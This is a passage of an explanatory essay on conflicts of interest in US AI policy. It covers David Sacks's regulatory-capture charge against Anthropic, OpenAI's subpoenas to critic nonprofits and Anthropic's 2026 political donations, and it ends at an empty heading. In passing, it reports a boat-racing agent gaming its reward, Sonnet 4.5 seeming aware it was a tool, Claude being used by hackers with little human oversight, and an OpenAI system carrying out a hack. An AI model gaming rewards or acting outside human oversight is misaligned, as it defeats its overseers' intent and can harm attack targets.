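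Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it took no position on the bill, was not a compliance auditing company and would not become one. It said that, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, later valued the shares he gave up at about $20 million.

The critics had a better case here than they have against Anthropic's investors. SB 1047 would have required a handful of rich companies to buy audits every year, which would very likely have increased demand for firms that test AI models. Hendrycks would have kept the gain himself, and $20 million is a lot of money for a researcher. By Thompson's definition this was a conflict of interest, even if Gray Swan never intended to sell audits.

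Hendrycks resolved the conflict of interest by divesting within a week of the article, which Moskovitz and Tallinn have not done. He gave up any future profit from the company and, as an unpaid adviser, kept only a personal tie to it. He was also a safety adviser to xAI, one of the developers the bill would have covered.

His decision to give up the shares is good evidence that he cared more about the bill than about them, but he made it only after a journalist had written about the shares. It also did little to stop the criticism. Fortune (2024) was still reporting the allegation in November, well after Newsom had vetoed the bill.

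## David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic in October 2025

Shortly after California enacted SB 53, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He did not mention the company's investors, but the charge affects them too, because if Anthropic frightened legislators into passing laws that raised its value, its shareholders profited even if they had not planned to.

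### Jack Clark's essay

The exchange began on 13 October 2025, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark recalled being frightened as a child by shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. With AI, he argued, people turn on the light and find real creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

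Clark argued that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and so do not fully understand what they have made. He described an experiment he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent steered in circles instead of finishing the race, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, because this let it keep hitting the same high-scoring barrel. Clark thought developers of language models still had this problem, since they can reward only something close to what they want.

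He gave two further reasons for fear. Anthropic's newest model, Sonnet 4.5, sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, and AI had begun to write parts of the software that developers use to build its successors. He said his argument did not depend on whether AI is conscious. He said he was optimistic about making AI work for people, but also "deeply afraid".

Clark wanted AI developers to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the general public, and he urged people to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, child safety and misbehaving AI systems. He named no bill and did not propose licensing. One passage, however, fits Sacks's reading. Clark predicted that "there will surely be some crisis", wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and wanted policy ideas ready for it. He may only have been describing how politics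 works, but a company planning to exploit public fear would also prepare its proposals in advance.

### From Sacks's post to Amodei's statement

Sacks replied on X the next day that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

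Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. The two did agree on some policies. In July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* had praised the administration's plans for faster data-centre permits and wider government use of AI, while asking for strict export controls and transparency standards.

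*Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described Sacks's post as the latest sign of a frustration that had been building for months. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and had criticised the administration over chip exports. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

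Other people with an interest in AI companies then took sides. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, had called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in it. Sacks answered by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against the president, which did not address what Hoffman had said about AI. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks. Sacks also denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use.

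On 21 October Amodei published a long reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), without naming Sacks. He listed the company's government contracts, defended its support for SB 53 and rejected the claim that its models were unusually biased. He also twice quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval.

### Is the fear sincere?

Sacks offered no evidence in his post for the charge of "fear-mongering." The word could mean that Clark does not believe his own warnings, or that he believes them but exaggerates.

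There is good evidence against the first reading. Clark and Amodei published their boat example in December 2016, more than four years before Anthropic had any investors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of judging corporate claims and concluded that the two men "aren't faking it". Even Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator hostile to the company, accepts that its employees are genuinely worried. His criticism, which is a serious one, is that this worry makes their work hypocritical, because by building AI they make it acceptable for anybody else to build it.

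The charge of exaggeration is harder to judge. According to Albergotti, Sacks thought that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market and that the predictions of disaster and mass unemployment had turned out wrong. Clark thought this conclusion was premature because AI might learn to improve itself. Nobody could settle the matter in October 2025. Since then, OpenAI's AI has carried out a hack of its own, which makes Clark's fear seem less far-fetched. Sacks still thinks people worry too much. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him telling an interviewer in September 2026, "I think this is becoming a panic".

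That same month he made a better argument than in the original post. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had urged both companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He opposed a system of government approval and preferred to discipline developers through product liability, which lets people harmed by a defective product sue its maker. By this argument, a company that really fears its product can stop making it without waiting for a law.

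Anthropic usually answers that a company that slows down alone will fall behind competitors, who will build the dangerous system anyway. This is a reasonable argument for a law that binds every company. But a company that wanted the law for commercial reasons would make the same argument, so voluntary restraint is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its requests for regulation.

Amodei barely addressed the question of fear. He wrote that Anthropic believes in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" and that there are risks it will not take "even if they would make money". He could have conceded that warnings can help sell a product. Clark praised Sonnet 4.5 as "excellent at coding" just before describing its unsettling self-awareness, and some customers may take a warning about a model's power as a recommendation. Anthropic would profit from that even if no legislature passed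 a law, so it would be advertising rather than regulatory capture.

### The "state regulatory frenzy"

American states had passed more than 100 laws on AI by December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Most restrict deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) or require companies to disclose how their models work. Sacks would need evidence about many of these laws to support his claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible", and he gave none.

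Anthropic played a smaller part than Sacks suggested in the three bills whose history is best known. It asked for a weaker version of California's SB 1047, and Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act as too broad. The company endorsed California's SB 53 only in September 2025, shortly before the legislature's final vote. A state senator wrote both California bills, and advocacy groups sponsored them.

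Anthropic did have some influence on SB 53. It was the only major AI laboratory to back the bill, and an endorsement from a company that would have to obey it probably helped. Anthropic was also involved in the bill's details, which is where Yandle thought bootleggers reveal themselves. Amodei wrote that the company had "proposed an early version" of the exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, which spared smaller companies and left Anthropic covered.

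Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, instead accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in" rules for the whole of America, Nolan reported. His account of who campaigned for the bills is more accurate than Sacks's. California's laws also reach further than most states' because, as Amodei noted, most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters there. But "sneak" is a strange word for a campaign that had lost once to a governor's veto and then spent another year in public hearings and negotiations.

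The best argument for Sacks's claim is that Anthropic helped to stop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Congress considered the moratorium in 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the administration's main budget legislation. It was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Amodei explained that he preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and had proposed one, but that the moratorium would have blocked the states "without offering a federal alternative". If the moratorium had passed, SB 53 could hardly have survived.

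The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic was one of many opponents, and it is implausible that one company decided such a lopsided vote. In December 2025, after a campaign in which Sacks played a prominent part, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered "onerous". OpenAI, Google and a16z had lobbied for such a measure.

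### Damage to startups

Amodei gave two answers to the claim that Anthropic was hurting startups. The first was that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He slightly overstated the exemption when he wrote that the law applies only to "the very largest AI companies", because the few startups that train models above the compute threshold still have light duties.

His second answer was that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He wrote that the company works with tens of thousands of them and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". This is persuasive about startups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't address those that train competing models or use a free open-weight model to avoid paying for Claude. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm wants its rivals to suffer and its customers to stay in business, and an AI startup can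 be a rival or a customer.

Sacks's allies have a more plausible complaint about the number of laws. Marc Andreessen wrote in November 2025 that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", as Michigan Public reported. A small company that makes video software could easily have to comply with a dozen deepfake laws with different definitions, and each might require legal advice.

But this complaint does not fit well with the rest of the accusation, because Sacks did not name a law that Anthropic promoted and that also hurts startups. The law that Anthropic is known to have supported barely affects them. The laws that may burden them are mostly about other subjects, and Sacks did not show that Anthropic had anything to do with those.

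### What Anthropic stood to gain

Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy, which it could have done even if the strategy failed. But he would still need to explain what the company hoped to gain. Earlier estimates suggest that complying with SB 53 and the RAISE Act costs Anthropic little and hardly burdens its rivals, so it would gain very little from those laws.

The risks of annoying the White House were larger. Anthropic's two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War was worth $100 million a year if paid out evenly. That is about 1.4% of the $7 billion in annualised revenue that Amodei reported, and twice the deliberately high guess of $50 million a year for complying with both state laws. A company interested only in money would therefore have had reason to keep quiet.

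A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic opposed the moratorium because state laws put pressure on Congress to pass a national law, which the company might expect to influence, having already proposed a national standard. Amodei's stated preference for federal rules is consistent with both this motive and an honest wish for uniform regulation.

A company's support for rules that cost it money is weaker evidence of good faith than people often assume, as Salop and Scheffman's model shows. If a testing requirement cost Anthropic $100 million a year but brought it $300 million in profit by delaying a rival, the company could truthfully tell legislators that it was volunteering to pay $100 million. The cost is evidence about motive only if it falls more heavily on Anthropic than on other companies, or if there is no compensating gain.

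Amodei's best example is a restriction that no law required. Anthropic refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they are, and he wrote that no other frontier AI company does the same. Anthropic loses revenue as a result, and its American competitors can take the customers it turns away. But Amodei gave no figure for the lost revenue, and the policy also has commercial advantages. It makes Anthropic more attractive to American defence agencies and makes it harder for Chinese developers to use Claude to build rival models.

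His support for export controls on chips is weaker evidence of sincerity, because the controls mainly burden Chinese developers. But they also annoy Nvidia, and Anthropic needs reasonable relations with Nvidia to buy its chips, so the company still gives something up by supporting them. On balance, Anthropic's record looks more like that of a company with sincere fears and ordinary commercial interests than one that invented its fears for commercial gain.

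### Yann LeCun and the hacking report

A month later Anthropic published a report on a hacking campaign by what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude to do most of the work, with almost no human oversight. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Senator Chris Murphy responded on X that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress made regulating it a national priority "tomorrow".

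Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He said they were frightening everyone with "dubious studies so that open-source models are regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that Meta had released many such models, although LeCun was reportedly preparing to leave the company.

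Some security professionals also disliked the report, for a different reason. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted one consultant who complained that Anthropic had not given defenders "a single IOC", or indicator of compromise. These indicators are technical traces, such as a suspicious file or internet address, that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Without any, outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. The consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", accusing Anthropic of boasting rather than lobbying.

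Others took the report seriously. Hashim wrote in *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* that people had expected attacks like this for some time, and that this one had come sooner than some expected. He also noted that open-weight models would eventually be capable of the same thing.

An obvious problem with LeCun's theory is that the hackers used Anthropic's own closed model, an unlikely example for a company trying to turn legislators against open models. But he had some reason to worry about what the report could lead to. Anthropic can cut off a customer who misuses Claude, while nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A legislator alarmed by the report might well conclude that open models are the greater danger, and banning them would send many of their users to companies such as Anthropic.

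Sacks returned to the same theme on his podcast in July 2026. Reuters reported that he had left his White House post in March, when his time as a temporary government employee ended, and become co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. He objected to treating Chinese open models as the product of stolen intellectual property, which he considered unproven. He argued that such a label would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), his examples were the American startups Cursor and Thinking Machines, which had both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

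This accusation is stronger than the one he made in 2025 because he named the startups at risk and explained how Anthropic could gain. A company that stopped using a free model might pay for Claude instead. The allegations of theft could still be true despite Anthropic's interest, and if they are, Anthropic has a legitimate grievance.

### Sacks's own investments

When Sacks accused Anthropic of profiting from policy, he was making policy and investing in AI himself. He kept working at Craft Ventures, a firm he helped found that has backed hundreds of startups, while serving without government pay as a "special government employee". Such employees may serve for up to 130 days in any 365. When Senator Warren's office (2025) published lawmakers' questions about whether Sacks was keeping to that limit, it explained that private firms may pay such employees while they serve.

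On 30 November 2025, after a long investigation, five reporters published *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* in The New York Times. They counted 708 technology investments that Sacks held directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. They also described policies that could help such companies, including an AI Action Plan that promoted military uses of AI while Sacks held stakes in makers of drones and other defence technology.

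Sacks had received two ethics waivers in March 2025. A waiver lets an official work on matters that affect their own finances, which criminal law would otherwise forbid. The White House wrote in the waivers that Sacks was selling or had sold most of his AI and cryptocurrency assets, including stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. It said the sales covered over 99% of the holdings that might raise a concern.

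The 99% and the 449 remaining investments seem to conflict because the two sides classified companies differently. The waivers listed 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware makers, though 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. The White House argued that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but accepted that many probably would. That concession is important because Sacks was helping to set the government's long-term policy on AI.

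Sacks rejected the whole story as a "nothing burger", and his lawyers wrote that he had taken every step the Office of Government Ethics asked for, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025). On his podcast he said the job had "cost me a lot of money" because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments. His spokeswoman said the ethics office had told him to sell some types of AI investment and keep others. Dozens of technology executives defended him, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025).

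Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. She told Michigan Public that they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis of the conflict.

Sacks may have followed every rule and still had a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense. A waiver permits an official to act despite a financial interest, but the official still has that interest. His losses on the investments he sold do not rule out a conflict either, because those he kept could still gain value from a change in policy. As a government official, he also had a clearer duty to the public than any private donor has.

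Sacks's public filings don't show how large the conflict was. They name the companies but omit the value of his remaining AI stakes and the dates of his sales. For Moskovitz and Tuna, the name of the nonprofit that holds their former shares is missing.

Sacks probably stood to profit if Washington overrode state AI laws, because Craft owns shares in the kind of startup he said those laws were damaging. He would gain little from overriding SB 53, which hardly affects startups. He had more to gain from blocking the many other state laws and from policies that expanded the AI industry as a whole.

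### What an accuser's interest proves

None of this shows that Sacks was wrong about Anthropic. A landlord may report a competitor's building for blocked fire exits because he hopes to attract its tenants, but the exits may still be blocked, and the inspector has to check them.

Gizmodo mocked Sacks as a critic of regulatory capture but acknowledged that capture is a real concern in AI. It was right to separate the critic from the concern. Anyone can investigate whether Anthropic caused the state laws, and whether those laws hurt startups, without knowing what Sacks owns. The legislative record weakens his accusation on both points, regardless of his shareholdings.

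Sacks's interest matters more where he asks people to take his word. He gave no evidence that Clark's fear was tactical, so readers had to decide how far to trust his judgment of Clark's motives. Someone who stood to gain from discrediting Anthropic deserves less trust on that point than a disinterested observer.

The same rule applies to Anthropic. Sacks invited people to discount Clark's warnings because the company might profit from them, but his own defenders rejected that argument when the Times used it against him. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, we would also have to reject Hoffman's praise, Musk's endorsement and LeCun's criticism, along with the views on regulation of almost everyone who knows much about AI. Internal messages in which Anthropic's staff discussed a bill's effect on a competitor would be far better evidence of a regulatory capture strategy than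 anyone's share portfolio, but Sacks didn't cite any such messages.

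## OpenAI's subpoenas asking who funds its critics

Sacks had no internal messages to support his accusation, but OpenAI had already tried to get such messages from its own critics. In August 2025, two months before Sacks's post, it began sending subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure or campaigned for AI bills. It wanted to know whether Elon Musk or another competitor was backing them.

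OpenAI could subpoena its critics because it was already in court with Musk. He had helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its purpose by building a profit-making business. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for its assets. OpenAI said he had tried and failed to bring Meta's Mark Zuckerberg into the bid (Malay Mail, 2025), which is why its subpoenas to small charities mention Zuckerberg.

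### Musk as donor and competitor

Moskovitz and Tallinn each held about 1% of Anthropic. Musk founded and controls xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, so he would receive a far larger share of any gain and could use the company to take advantage of it.

Musk's best-known gift to an AI safety group was $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, in January 2015. xAI did not exist until 2023, so his stake in it cannot explain that gift. His foundation gave the institute more money later, but the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it far more in 2021, about $665 million. Musk's largest gift to a nonprofit concerned with AI safety went to OpenAI itself, about $38 million by his side's count in the lawsuit.

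The most suspicious episode is Musk's signing of the institute's March 2023 letter in the same month that he incorporated xAI. The letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. xAI had not yet built a model, so it had nothing to pause and could have used the time to catch up. But Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014, and he may have signed out of sincere concern.

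Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 in August 2024 is weaker evidence of self-interest. The bill would have covered xAI as well, so he could have gained only if OpenAI had found it harder to comply than xAI did.

The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring fits the theory of raising rivals' costs much better, since blocking the restructuring would have burdened OpenAI but not Musk's xAI. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in late 2025. If a court order had reduced that by 10%, and xAI had gained a tenth of the lost value, xAI would have been $5 billion better off without any compliance costs. OpenAI had good reason to wonder whether Musk was paying other people to oppose the restructuring.

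### What OpenAI demanded

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that by October 2025 at least seven nonprofits had said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI. OpenAI also served three people personally.

| Recipient | When served | What OpenAI is known to have requested |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin | August 2025 | Links to Musk and Meta, all funders, OpenAI's governance, SB 53 |
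| The Midas Project, and its founder, Tyler Johnston | August 2025 | Links to Musk and Meta, all funders, OpenAI's governance and investors |
| Future of Life Institute, and its president, Max Tegmark | Tegmark in August, the institute on 2 October | "Quite broad" requests, according to the institute |
| San Francisco Foundation | Not reported | Links to Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, OpenAI's structure |
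| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Not reported | All funders, OpenAI's governance, SB 1047, and AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring |
| Ekō | Not reported | All funders, OpenAI's governance |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published all nine requests to Encode. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is fiercely critical of the company, transcribes them. Several concerned any part Musk had played in founding Encode, any gift he had made "directly or indirectly", and any coordination with him over an open letter to OpenAI. Two others also covered dealings with the Future of Life Institute and Meta.

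The remaining requests covered much more than Musk. OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever given Encode money, with amounts and dates, and for every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance. It also asked for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". California's legislature was still debating that bill at the time, and Encode was one of its sponsors.

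None of the nine requests named Anthropic or its investors. Only the demand for a complete list of funders would have revealed money from them.

### OpenAI's reasons

Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, said the company was trying to expose conflicts of interest. She said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder.

Kwon gave a fuller explanation on 10 October, after Calvin had described the subpoena on X. Encode, though not a party to the case, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk and said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with "third parties who have a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).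 Kwon called subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He later added that other groups, "some of them suddenly newly formed", had also campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that this raised the same question about them.

A safety group could oppose the restructuring, as Musk did, without taking his money or liking him. Many people who worry about AI thought a charity set up to develop it safely was about to lose control of the technology and much of its wealth. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused to block the change but offered an early trial because of "the public interest at stake", according to Fortune (2025).

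Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, gave the most detailed reply to Kwon, which thezvi quotes. Page disclosed that he had campaigned against the restructuring with several of the groups. He argued that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. Encode's brief already included information about its funding. Three of the other recipients (The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) had not filed a brief. All four groups had campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk.

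Page accepted that OpenAI had a right to some information. The company had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing it, so it could ask outsiders for evidence of this if its requests were narrow and well founded. A request for information about gifts from Musk would probably have qualified, but a request for everything Encode had written about SB 53 is very hard to defend on the same ground.

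Kwon answered that lawyers normally start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. Opposing lawyers do negotiate such requests, but The Midas Project's only employee had to find a lawyer before he could do so. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to bring it into line with other standards. In one of those comments, the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

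### The denials and the complaint of intimidation

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to anyone there. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". His organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation told Field that it had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and said it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

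Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. A sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinner time with a demand for private messages, including some with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Kwon replied that deputies often serve legal papers part-time and that this one had called ahead.

The subpoenas burdened their recipients, whatever OpenAI intended. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. At The Midas Project, a $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of a year's income. Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused him, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. His sources also had reason to worry, because full compliance would have given OpenAI records of his confidential conversations with former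 employees, which he had drawn on for a long report about the company.

OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He thought Musk was "certainly out to get us", but did not want OpenAI to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member who had tried to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

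The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. He said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases. Kwon made Lee's explanation harder to believe by defending the requests instead of withdrawing them. But nobody has published evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended, so critics who object to speculation about Encode's motives should be careful about speculating on OpenAI's.

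### What a list of donors could have shown

If Encode had complied and its records had shown a $500,000 gift from Musk in 2024, that would have meant Encode had supported a donor's side in court while denying that he was a donor. The judge and California's legislators would have had good reason to trust it less.

To show that Musk's business had shaped Encode's position, OpenAI would have needed evidence that Encode would otherwise have said something different, not just proof that Musk had funded it. It might have found a message from Musk's staff asking for the brief, or a draft that changed after the money arrived. Failing that, it could have looked for positions that made sense for Musk's company, xAI, but not for a safety group. Encode's sponsorship of SB 1047 is evidence against such influence, because the bill would have regulated xAI along with OpenAI.

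The Future of Life Institute is a useful test because nobody disputes that Musk gave it money. Its AI Safety Index grades developers on their safety practices. In July 2025, a month before OpenAI subpoenaed the institute's president, the index gave OpenAI a C and xAI a D. An organisation working for xAI's commercial benefit would be unlikely to have graded xAI below its main target. The grades do not rule out a subtler influence on which subjects the institute chooses, but showing that would require evidence about those choices, not just the date and size of a gift.

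The groups deny taking money from Musk, but a charity that takes none may still depend on a donor with shares in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI just as directly. So it was fair to ask who funds these groups, and legislators might reasonably want to know. But a group can answer by publishing the names of its main donors, without handing its private correspondence to a company it criticises.

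American law gives donors some protection from forced disclosure. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because the rule could deter people from supporting unpopular causes. A company that can damage its critics' careers or funding may deter them as effectively.

### What came of the subpoenas

OpenAI got very little from the subpoenas. Encode formally objected and said it would hand over no documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. Kwon wrote in October 2025 that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. He added that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side gathers evidence, was "now closed," and admitted that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

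No court is known to have ruled on whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper. The August 2025 rebuke that critics often cite concerned a related matter, OpenAI's requests for evidence about Musk's attempt to buy it. A magistrate judge had allowed OpenAI to seek that evidence, but then said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope" of what the company was after. At the end of that month, the court temporarily blocked further discovery on the bid and Meta's part in it, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

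OpenAI has never published evidence that Musk funded Encode, The Midas Project or the San Francisco Foundation. Nobody independent has checked the denials against the organizations' accounts.

OpenAI went ahead with the restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft received 27% of the business, and OpenAI said its nonprofit arm would keep control, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in 2026 that the subpoenas were one reason nonprofit leaders remained uneasy about the new structure.

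In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI's Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). He cited a New Yorker report that Musk had hired investigators to gather damaging material on Altman. The California attorney general's office told ArcaMax that he was reviewing the letter.

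Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims (Fortune, 2026). The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also never reached OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which alleged that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. This defence was the part of the case closest to the accusation that he was suing for commercial advantage. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS.

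In a second case, Musk's companies X Corp and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Musk's companies are openly suing as competitors, and Encode's funding has no obvious bearing on the case.

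## Anthropic's election money and draft federal bill in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic openly paid for advocacy, whereas OpenAI had suspected a competitor of secretly paying its critics. Anthropic paid directly rather than through a donor, so any value a rule adds goes to the company and its owners. Anthropic also drafted the law it wanted, and the draft leaked in October.

### $40 million for Public First Action

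On 12 February Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group led by Republican and Democratic strategists. The company said it was giving the money because AI was advancing fast, no federal framework was in sight and "vast resources" had gone to opposing political groups.

The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its funders include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on electing supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First Action's founders set up the group in 2025 to counter Leading the Future, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group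 backing AI regulation*.

Public First Action wants transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts something stronger. Anthropic wrote that these policies were not "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer", since they would bring it more scrutiny. That claim is overstated, because chip controls burden its Chinese competitors and transparency rules add little work for Anthropic, which already publishes most of what they require. Its denial that it was trying to hold back small developers is more credible, because it wants the transparency rules to cover only companies with the most powerful models.

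Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million for the group. If nobody else gave in between, this brought the company's share of the group's money to about 40%.

Anthropic added that neither gift could "be used to influence the election of any candidate". This restriction may change very little. Suppose a group has $100 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If one donor reserves $40 million of that for education, the group can still spend as planned by using other donors' money for elections. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that Public First Action is tied to two super PACs, one for each party.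 In February its Democratic arm spent $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a super PAC backed by AI billionaires had already spent $1.1 million attacking him.

Anthropic did well on disclosure, since American law generally lets a group of this kind keep its donors' names private. Super PACs must name their donors in federal filings, but if a donor is an advocacy group, the filing may name only that group and not its donors.

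Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Spending $40 million is a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. A rule that raised its value by 0.5% would be worth $7.5 billion at the listing price, so the gifts would pay for themselves if they made such a rule about half a percentage point more likely to pass. A shareholder with 1% of the company would have to make the rule 53 percentage points more likely to pass to justify the same spending.

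### What the leaked draft would do

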